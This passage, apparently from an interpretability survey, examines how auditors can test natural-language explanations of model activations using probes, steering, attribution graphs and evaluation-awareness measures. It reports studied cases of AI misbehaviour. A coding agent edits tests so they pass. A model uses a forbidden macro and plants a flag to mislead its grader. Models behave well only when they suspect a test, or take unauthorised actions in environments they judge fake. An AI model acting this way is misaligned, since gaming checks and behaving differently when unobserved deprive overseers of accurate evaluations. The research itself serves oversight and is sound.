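The self-prediction experiments are mild evidence that the information is often absent or hard to extract. When Qwen3-8B judged its own transcript, it could draw on its activations at every layer and token, far more than an NLA receives, yet it did no better than Llama. An informative next step would be to train probes at many layers on cases that look the same in the text, such as Bazzani and Mossing's influenced and uninfluenced wrong answers. Success would show that the tools miss information in the activations, but failure would be harder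 to interpret because the information could be in a form that the probes can't read.

### What a successful prediction leaves open

Even when an edit has the predicted effect, different internal processes could have produced it. One model might choose the marked option because the squares had marked the correct answer 30 times and it treats them as reliable. Another might represent the correct answer internally but choose the marked option to agree with whoever placed the square. Removing the square would change both models' answers. Bazzani and Mossing designed their test with this distinction in mind, since auditors want to know whether a model was confused or sycophantic, but the test can't distinguish between the two.

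More edits can rule out some accounts of the model's process, but others will usually fit all the results. For example, if the prompt stated that someone had placed the squares at random, a model that had used them as evidence should ignore them. A model that had followed them to please people might still do so, or it might infer that nobody had a preference.

Changing the prompt can also leave the behaviour the same even though the claim is true. The coding agent might have two reasons to edit the tests, the exit code and the user's impatience, either of which would be enough. Removing only one would not change its behaviour, so an auditor who tested them separately would wrongly dismiss both. The auditor would catch this mistake by removing both at once.

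Nor does a correct prediction show that the explanation behind it describes this particular model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a new question:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Step-by-step reasoning written by Llama-3-8B raised accuracy in predicting Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points and accuracy in predicting two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the text and the question, which would help predict any competent model's answers. An auditor can run the same check by testing an explanation's prediction about a prompt edit on a different model. If both models respond to the edit in the same way, the explanation may have captured how language models generally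 react to such a prompt, and its claims about the original model's reasoning need separate evidence.

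## Testing a claim by reading or changing the activation

Editing the prompt can show that a hint mattered, but not what state it produced inside the model. To test a claim about that state, an auditor has to work with the activation itself. One way is to read the activation with a second tool that doesn't output English and check whether it detects what the explanation describes. Another is to change the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

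### Reading the activation with a second tool

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for one property, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. They name each feature by finding what the texts that activate it most have in common.

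Both tools are much simpler than a verbalizer, so their output is presumably less likely to be made up. In the coding agent example, an auditor could train a probe on prompts that differ only in whether a program or a person grades the work, then apply it to the activation just before the agent's edit. The training prompts should describe the grader in many ways, or the probe may only learn to detect the word "program".

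Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between sparse autoencoder features and NLA explanations. They add that agreement is hard to measure because the claims in explanations are often more specific than the concepts that features capture. Explanations can therefore agree with the features and still contain many false details. For example, a feature for Korean history would support an explanation that named the wrong Korean chronicle.

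Agreement about a topic is even weaker evidence about the topic's role in the model's reasoning. A feature for grading might be active because the prompt mentions tests, because the model is predicting a grade in the next sentence, or because the model is choosing an edit based on how a grader would score it. In each case, the feature would be consistent with an explanation that mentions a grader. The feature's name doesn't help much to tell these cases apart, because researchers test a name by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely tends to occur with it.

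Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information that can be read from a model's activations differs from the information the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They ranked the model's sparse autoencoder features by how closely each matched a probe that reads truth from the activations, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

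They then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on, and 1% for random features. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. But much of what the probe used evidently had little effect on the model's answers.

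Even the influential features didn't behave quite as the word "truth" suggests. In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the model became more inclined to answer "False" without becoming more honest.

A second tool can also miss a state that is present. In the audit of the Haiku variant that exploited its graders, the sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. An auditor who required a matching feature would have rejected the correct explanation. Conversely, if a probe finds a concept that no explanation mentions, the verbalizer may be unable to express it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

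### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

An NLA allows a more direct test, because its reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into a change to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Take the activation h at one token and have the verbalizer explain it.
2. Change one idea in the explanation, for example "rabbit" to "mouse", and leave the rest alone.
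3. Have the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each version.
4. Subtract the original reconstruction from the edited one to get the difference d.
5. Run the target model again and add d to the activation at that token, after rescaling it.
6. Sample what the model writes and compare it with what it writes without the change.

The rescaling in step 5 works like this:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

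Here α sets the strength. If α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

For example, suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the edit moves the reconstruction by only (0.1, 0). With α at 0.5, the formula adds (2.5, 0), which is 25 times the original difference. Real edits may need similar amplification. For the Qwen NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, changing one token of an explanation turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, when it was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. Two vectors of length 1 that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by about 0.028, so an α of 0.5 would multiply the difference by about 18. Any noise in the difference grows by the same factor, so it is sensible to average over several explanations and try several strengths.

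The explanation leaves out much of what is in h. Using the difference preserves that information, whereas replacing h with the edited reconstruction would destroy it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about editing features. If the method keeps whatever the reconstruction missed, an edit that changes nothing has no effect on the model, but substituting the reconstruction may change the model's behavior even without an edit.

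### From a rabbit to a mouse

The first test used a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break predicted a rhyme about a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then steered Opus 4.6 at that one token using the difference between the two versions. The second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

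This worked in roughly half of the runs. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But they accounted for fewer than 80% of the lines, because some verses became incoherent, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Direct replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it reliably produced "mouse", using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. It may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at another layer, because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

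The experiment supports the claim that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", because the edit both removes "rabbit" and adds "mouse". Adding enough of a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may just have promoted text containing that word.

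Editing a claim that is probably false would be a useful comparison. The same explanation mentions a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. If changing "jacket" to "hat" put hats into the verse just as reliably, successful steering would not help an auditor tell true claims from false ones. Deleting the rabbit from the explanation without naming another animal would also help, since a model that had lost its plan should choose more varied rhymes.

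### From a reward to a penalty

The second case comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Its developers had told the model not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything like that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how a model represents its grader in a simpler setting, the toy prompt in which the user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code rewards even ones.

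They chose the closing bracket of the reward line, where the explanations strongly described the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized", and averaged the resulting vector over five explanations. They added this average at that one token, sampled an answer, and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

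This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit doesn't contain the answer. The word "even" appears in both versions, so promoting words from the edited text wouldn't explain a switch to odd numbers. Opus 4.6 also chose even numbers more often when the researchers increased the reward in the prompt, which is independent evidence that the reward matters. However, the choice was fragile enough that rounding in the computation could change it, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

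Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a latent belief that the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that steering with the edited explanation works much like telling the model in its prompt that even answers lose points. On this reading, the experiment shows that the model's internal state helps cause the choice, but that state could be just a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The same doubt applies when researchers use steering to change whether a model seems to believe it is being tested.

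The edited activation is at the reward line, which comes before the user's request. Information flows only forwards, so the activation can't contain a decision about which number to give this user, but it could still contain a general leaning towards even numbers.

To separate that leaning from a representation of the reward, a further experiment could apply the same vector but ask the model for whatever number earns the lowest reward. A model that represented even numbers as penalized should now choose an even number, while a model that had only gained a leaning towards odd numbers should still choose an odd one. If the model chose an even number, people could still debate whether to call the state a belief, but the result would show that the state combines with different goals as a belief does.

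We can't conclude much about Mythos Preview from either reading. The toy experiment tests whether a representation of a reward affects a choice between odd and even. According to the explanations of the macro script, the model meant to mislead someone. That is a claim about motive, and it has to be tested separately.

### Choosing a control for steering

Adding any large vector to an activation may disturb the model, so steering experiments need a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If they don't produce the effect, the size of the disturbance can't explain it. But this control is weak. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.02 (1/√2048), so a random vector is almost perpendicular to every direction the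 model uses to represent something. It may do little simply because most of the directions it moves the activation along barely affect the model.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the model used the expert's suggestion again when it later explained its answer.

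In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along this direction had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, which produced a direction with no information about the option. Changing the activations along that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from how the original direction was built rather than what it represented.

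For an edited explanation, the equivalent control is an irrelevant edit passed through the same reconstructor. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The last paragraph of each NLA explanation predicts what text comes next. Vitenko edited it in two ways, so that one version predicted a check, such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and the other predicted the next step of the solution. Vitenko then added the difference once, at a break between paragraphs, with α at only 0.25, and counted how often the next paragraph opened with doubt.

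| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The two edits serve as controls for each other. Both went through the reconstructor, but only the edit towards doubt made doubt more common before ordinary paragraphs, and only the edit towards continuing made doubt much less common before "Wait". At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so results at those strengths would not have shown that the edit's meaning mattered.

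The results were less consistent when Vitenko averaged the edits into fixed directions. The direction for continuing, built from 35 points in a single solution, shortened the model's output on a standard set of school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The direction for doubt came from the same 35 explanations but didn't clearly increase doubt at any strength. One reason may be that all 35 points came just before the model expressed doubt anyway, so the edit had little to add. An auditor who saw only this failure might wrongly conclude that the activations had nothing to do with doubt.

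Vitenko also did not test whether the method needs the verbalizer. Feeding handwritten sentences about checking and continuing directly into the reconstructor might give a similar direction. If so, successful steering would show that the reconstructor can turn those words into an effective vector, but not that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

To test the claim that the coding agent thinks the exit code is what gets graded, an auditor could change "the exit code" to "the written summary" in the explanation and predict that the agent will edit the tests less often. As controls, the auditor could change "angry user" to "cheerful user" in the same explanation, and change "the exit code" to "the written summary" in an explanation from a session without a grader. The vectors added to the activations should all have the same length. If the agent edited the tests less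 often only after the first change, the claim would have passed a demanding test.

### An answer stored before the tool call

Steering shows that a state can affect the output, but some claims are about how the model reached its answer, such as the claim that Opus 4.6 didn't use the rigged tool's result of 492 because it had retrieved 491, an answer stored before the call.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to an output. The method uses gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger or weaker. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the answer the model wrote, but the features for the answer it had computed earlier contributed more.

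This is much stronger evidence than agreement about a topic. A probe could find 491 in the final activation whether the model had stored the answer earlier or recalculated it after the tool returned its output. The graph distinguishes these cases because it shows when the answer appeared and where the model later read it from.

A link based on gradients is still an estimate, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that it is not interchangeable with a link that researchers have confirmed by intervening. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers intervened by swapping out the Texas feature. Šekrst and Geld add that the Dallas graph came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, so it described Claude only as accurately as that network imitated it. The intervention was a better test because the researchers measured its effect on Claude's own output.

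The equivalent test for the arithmetic problem would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features before the tool call and see whether the model then reported 492. If it did, the stored answer would have been necessary for reporting 491. If the model reported 491 anyway, the explanation could still be right, because the model might have recalculated the answer once the stored one was gone.

Neither experiment would establish why the model preferred its own answer. The system prompt told it that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but that it should report results accurately. The model may have judged the tool to be faulty, or the stored answer may have had a stronger influence on the output without the model assessing the tool at all.

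### Training a model so that a probe can check it

All of these tests depend on the relevant content being readable from the activation. RECAP, the method that Hiskias Dingeto introduced in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* in July 2026, trains the target model to make it so. During training, small linear classifiers read the activation at a chosen layer and predict facts about the text, such as whether a certain word has appeared recently. Their error becomes part of the model's own training objective:

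total loss = language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

Here w sets how much the classifiers' errors add to the model's training loss, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts readable. The model could learn to encode those facts in a way that only these classifiers can read, so Dingeto measures success with new probes fitted after training.

In toy stories with known facts, the new probes read the chosen content perfectly. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting these words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without the extra training.

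Language-modelling loss rises more when the model has to keep more content readable. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 1% on average, though the margin of error includes zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13% to 18%. In an early version with 512 words, nothing became readable, but the classifiers still achieved a low error by always predicting that a word was absent. Only the new probes detected the failure.

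When a verbalizer was trained on the improved Pythia model, 44% of the words it named were correct, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The probe was a much better check. On the improved model, it scored 0.965 at ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones, and 0.952 when an adversary chose false claims that kept the reconstruction score high. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance against the same adversary.

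An auditor can't add this protection to a finished model without further training, and it fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning without the classifiers. It also covers only the chosen content; the RECAP model had no advantage for words outside the list.

The more basic limit is that RECAP's definition of faithfulness explicitly leaves out whether a claim describes what the model goes on to compute. Dingeto calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and the reconstruction depends on it. In one test, a probe could read the chosen content from the activation, but altering that activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model hardly used the content.

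Training the classifiers also requires correct labels, which are easy to supply for words in a text. But nobody can label thousands of ordinary activations by whether the model intended to deceive, so RECAP can't yet make intentions checkable in the same way.

### Training explainers on the results of interventions

Labels can also come from experiments on the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations or its input, recorded the result, and trained an explainer to predict it.

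In one task, the target model completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the sentence, the position and the inserted vector, and had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another task, it had to predict what would happen to the answer to a multiple-choice question if the researchers removed a hint from the question.

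After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of changing its own activations 64% of the time, up from 5%, and the result of removing a hint 83% of the time, up from 9%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same questions about Qwen, reached 54% and 58%. Li and colleagues take Qwen's higher accuracy as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, although the later CHIVE experiments found no such advantage in predicting the effects of prompt edits.

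Unlike training on reconstruction, this training rewards an explainer for being right about causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training verbalizers on both objectives. So far, the interventions have been simple and limited to short factual sentences and multiple-choice questions. An explainer can also predict that "the answer would change to Italy" without describing a motive. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings, people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

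The follow-up work *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied models trained to explain how hints affect them. When researchers altered a model's activations, its answer and explanation tended to shift in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.527 for a comparison model. This suggests that the answer and explanation had come to depend on some of the same internal states. An auditor could run a similar test on an NLA by steering the target at an early layer and checking whether explanations from a later layer change along with the target's behaviour.

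This kind of training can go wrong by changing the behaviour it is meant to describe, which matters particularly in audits. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, points out that a developer can make a description match a behaviour by changing either one. Changing the behaviour may be a good way to improve a model, but an auditor who wants to know what a model was already doing needs that model to stay fixed while only the explainer learns.

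### What each test can refute

A failed test usually refutes only a narrower claim than the explanation makes, because the state the explanation describes may be in another layer or in a form the test can't detect. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as showing only that a claim is "not established".

| Test | What it can refute | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | That a weighted sum can recover the content at this layer and token | Whether the model uses the content |
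| Sparse autoencoder features | That this autoencoder has an active feature for the topic | Whether the feature's name describes its role |
| Editing and steering | That this edit, at this place and strength, changes the output more than an irrelevant edit does | Whether the original activation held the state, and whether the state is a belief |
| Attribution graph | That the claimed route contributed more to this output than its rivals | Whether blocking the route would change the output, and why the model favoured it |
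| Probe on a RECAP-trained model | A particular claim about content chosen during training | Whether the model acts on that content, and anything outside the chosen list |
| Explainer trained on interventions | Nothing until the auditor runs the intervention it predicts | Why the intervention has the effect it does |

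## A worked case, whether the model believes it is being tested

Developers test a new model in simulated scenarios before release to predict how it will behave with real users. The prediction may be wrong if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this with an NLA on Opus 4.6.

In one scenario, Opus 4.6 reads that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning contained no mention of a test. But an explanation of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

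The transcript is equally consistent with a model that rejects blackmail on principle and a model that recognized the scenario as a set-up. Knowing that the transcript came from an evaluation doesn't help, because researchers can test Opus 4.6 without it believing it is being tested. Unlike with the secret-word models, nobody had planted a belief in Opus 4.6, so there was no known answer to score the explanation against.

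The explanation also supports several claims of different strength. The weakest is that the scenario was constructed, which is true of the prompt. A stronger claim is that the activation represents the scenario as constructed, which is about what the activation encodes. The claim that the model thinks somebody is testing it goes further, and the claim that it spared Kyle for that reason goes further still.

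### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers built three vectors from pairs of matched prompts. In one set, for example, an agent recognised that it was in a test in one prompt of each pair but not in the other. The researchers then steered the model away from each vector, at about the highest strength that left its writing normal, and repeated their simulated audits.

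Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to do harm. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Control vectors built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect.

Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to depend on a state related to tests. The dependence was modest, since the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. The vectors may also represent carefulness, because an agent that recognises a test is usually careful. Steering against them could then make the model less careful, whatever it believed about its situation.

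### Counting suspicious transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured suspicion in Opus 4.6 on sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. The NLA explained the activation at each token.
3. A language model acting as grader decided whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark.
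4. They counted the transcript as aware if the grader flagged any of the 50 explanations.

The main difficulty was distinguishing explanations that referred to a test from those that described the task. On MMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, the grader flagged an explanation that mentioned "MMLU-style question conventions" but not one that described a Nigerian exam answer. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

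That agreement rate is weak evidence about false alarms, because the grader has 50 chances to raise one in each transcript. If it wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, it would flag about 78% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). The real rate must be far lower, since the grader flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

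The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With 50 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 8% on another evaluation could still be noise.

The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion. The rate of voiced suspicion exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic gives two of the higher rates in its announcement: 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Both are above the top of the interval for the noise floor. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

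### A suspicion the explanations missed

In the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. Sampling may explain part of this gap, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the model voiced suspicion in only a small share of them. If that share were 40 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all 40 about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

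But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that explanations of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention it. The tool can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has just written or is about to write. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in 50 explanations should not conclude that the model did not suspect one.

A deliberately chosen position may work better than a random one. In the audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no sign of suspicion, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some suspicion, most of it unspoken. In real use of Claude Code, explanations suggested suspicion in seven of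 about 2,700 turns. An auditor can't compare these figures with the rates for Opus 4.6, because these count turns and those count transcripts.

Anthropic tried a second tool on Mythos Preview, a linear probe built from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe the same situation without announcing one. The probe agreed only weakly with the explanations. Anthropic considers the probe somewhat noisy, and the two tools may also respond to different things. The researchers were most confident about transcripts that both tools flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market and refused to buy enriched uranium for a simulated user. It wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the explanations described a safety evaluation.

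### Three ways to move the measure

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly.

They first compared evaluations with real use, and the measure was much lower in real use. The real transcripts included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or for attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules). Flagged conversations look more like alignment tests than ordinary conversations do, so including them makes the comparison stricter.

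Next, they steered Opus 4.6 with vectors built from a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations, steering towards the announced test raised the measure and steering away lowered it, even for exam-style benchmarks on which the model never voiced suspicion. They also checked older transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, in which the model had been steered away from test awareness at increasing strengths. On six, both measured and voiced suspicion were near zero from the start. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

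Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers left the system prompts alone because the tasks depended on them, so any clues in those prompts remained.

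### Under test, or merely artificial?

Šekrst and Geld accept that these manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but they object that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

The objection is strong against two of the manipulations. Evaluations usually look more artificial than real requests, and the realistic rewrites made the prompts look less artificial. Someone who comes across an old exam question in a textbook can recognise it without thinking that they are sitting an exam. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but that explanation may reflect only that the task looked familiar. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts also support the objection, since the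 grader apparently flagged them just because their subject was evaluation.

The steering results are harder to attribute to artificial wording, because the vectors came from a prompt that announced a test. However, the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The explanations could therefore mention tests more often simply because the activation given to the verbalizer contained the test vector. Steering away from the vector gives somewhat better evidence, since it lowered a measure that had been high without any intervention. This suggests that the model's unsteered state overlaps with its representation of an announced test, although a model can represent a test without believing that one is under way.

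Alignment tests are full of harmful subject matter, but that can't be the whole explanation for the measure's response to them, because the measure stayed low on the flagged real conversations. Jailbreak attempts often use contrived role-play, so the low rate is also some evidence against the simplest version of the artificiality objection. How much evidence depends on how many of the flagged messages looked contrived. Anthropic cautions in the Mythos Preview system card that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes real work than in the Claude Code sessions it used as a control.

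Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They note that a measured rate of 20% does not mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being in a test, and they call the rule of flagging any of 50 explanations arbitrary. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. If one evaluation scores 26% and another 5%, the model may be more suspicious of the first, or the first may simply look more artificial.

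The verbalizer, rather than the target, could also be inferring that the prompt is a test, just as an oracle might infer that a user is Irish when the target had not. More realistic wording would lower the measure in this case too, because the verbalizer would have fewer clues that the prompt is a test.

### What later models add

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports that the model's awareness of being evaluated was significant and not always verbalized. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model's voiced suspicion of being tested was in line with that of earlier models, and described some cases where the suspicion was unspoken. An investigating agent had used an NLA to read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model.

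In some of these transcripts, the explanations suggested that the model thought it was in a test and behaved well without mentioning the test. In others, they suggested that it thought the environment was fake and recognised a chance to do something unauthorised, and it took the chance anyway. The agent read transcripts chosen for being concerning, so the findings can't show how common either pattern is. One explanation, from a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, described "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". That phrase contains two claims, that the conversation is artificial and that somebody is assessing it.

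The difference could affect what a model does. A model that expects an assessment has a reason to behave well, whereas one that only thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in deleting a database it believes isn't real. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 includes a separate score for seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less prone to such actions than Mythos 5.

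Voiced suspicion is much easier to measure than unspoken suspicion, but one can change without the other. Opus 4.6 voiced less suspicion than its predecessor, yet Anthropic had other evidence that it could often tell tests from real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later versions of Opus would get better at recognising tests and mention it less. Anthropic has since found significantly more voiced suspicion in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced it more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. These increases could mean that the models suspect tests more often, or only that they mention their suspicions more often.

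### A proposed experiment

To separate a belief about being tested from a response to artificial wording, researchers need to vary the two independently. This is difficult because a model learns about its setting only from text. A test that matched real use in every detail would give it nothing to suspect, and a prompt that announced a test would let the verbalizer simply repeat the announcement. The proposal here is to teach the model in advance what a neutral-looking detail means:

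1. Fine-tune a copy of the target on documents about an invented help desk. According to these documents, ticket numbers that start with 7 come from evaluators running safety tests, and numbers that start with 4 come from live customers.
2. Collect real requests, some in everyday language and some that happen to look artificial, such as a pasted exam question or a form that a script filled in. Include borderline requests that the model sometimes grants and sometimes refuses.
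3. Run each request once with a 4 number and once with a 7 number, changing nothing else.
4. Explain the activations just before the reply begins, using a verbalizer built from the original model, which never saw the documents. Count how many explanations mention a test.

The two readings make these predictions:

| Wording | Ticket number | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state tracks artificial wording |
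|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Live customer | Few mentions of a test | Few mentions |
| Artificial | Live customer | Few mentions | Many mentions |
| Everyday | Evaluator | Many mentions | Few mentions |
| Artificial | Evaluator | Many mentions | Many mentions |

Real results would probably be mixed, because a model could reasonably treat artificial wording as a sign of a test. We would then need to compare the sizes of the two effects. Suppose that 5%, 15%, 45% and 50% of explanations mentioned a test, from the top row to the bottom. Changing the ticket number would add 37.5 percentage points on average and changing the wording only 7.5, which would favour the claim that the model believes it is being tested.

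A second copy of the target should learn that a 7 only marks the help desk's Leeds office. If explanations of its activations mentioned tests as often as explanations of the first copy's did, the mentions would be due to the text rather than to what the model had learned. This control also covers a verbalizer that recognises tests by itself, because the verbalizer would have no information of its own about what a 7 means to either copy.

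Even a clear effect of the ticket number could come from an association between the number and the idea of testing, so the experiment should include a prediction about behaviour. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview away from test awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse. If a 7 number leads the model to believe it is in a safety test, the model should therefore grant fewer borderline requests with a 7 number than with a 4 number, whatever their wording. If only artificial wording matters, the number should not affect how many it grants.

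A third copy of the model could learn that the evaluators are looking for needless refusals. If it believed that a 7 meant such a test, it should grant more borderline requests with a 7, not fewer. A state that only made the model more cautious would not produce this reversal. If the number changed the explanations but not the behaviour, the model might still believe it was being tested, because a model may recognise a test without acting differently, as some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts suggest.

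A planted belief may be easier to read than one that forms naturally, so reading one successfully would not show that the state in the blackmail scenario was also a belief. To test for a link, researchers could train a probe to separate test tickets from live ones using only requests in everyday language, then apply it to the same copy's activations on the blackmail scenario. The copy would need to learn several different markers of a test, with some held back from the probe's training, or the probe might detect only the digit 7. The probe would not have had artificial wording as a clue in training, so if it also responded to the blackmail scenario, the case for a belief about being tested would be considerably stronger.

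## Recording what has been shown in an audit

An auditor who has tested the claims in an explanation has to record which ones have support from outside the tool and which rest only on the verbalizer's wording, so that a second auditor can judge them. Bazzani and Mossing describe NLAs as common in pre-release audits and take both their examples from Anthropic's system cards. Those cards usually contain enough detail to separate the two kinds of claim, but readers often have to do this themselves.

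### What published audits report

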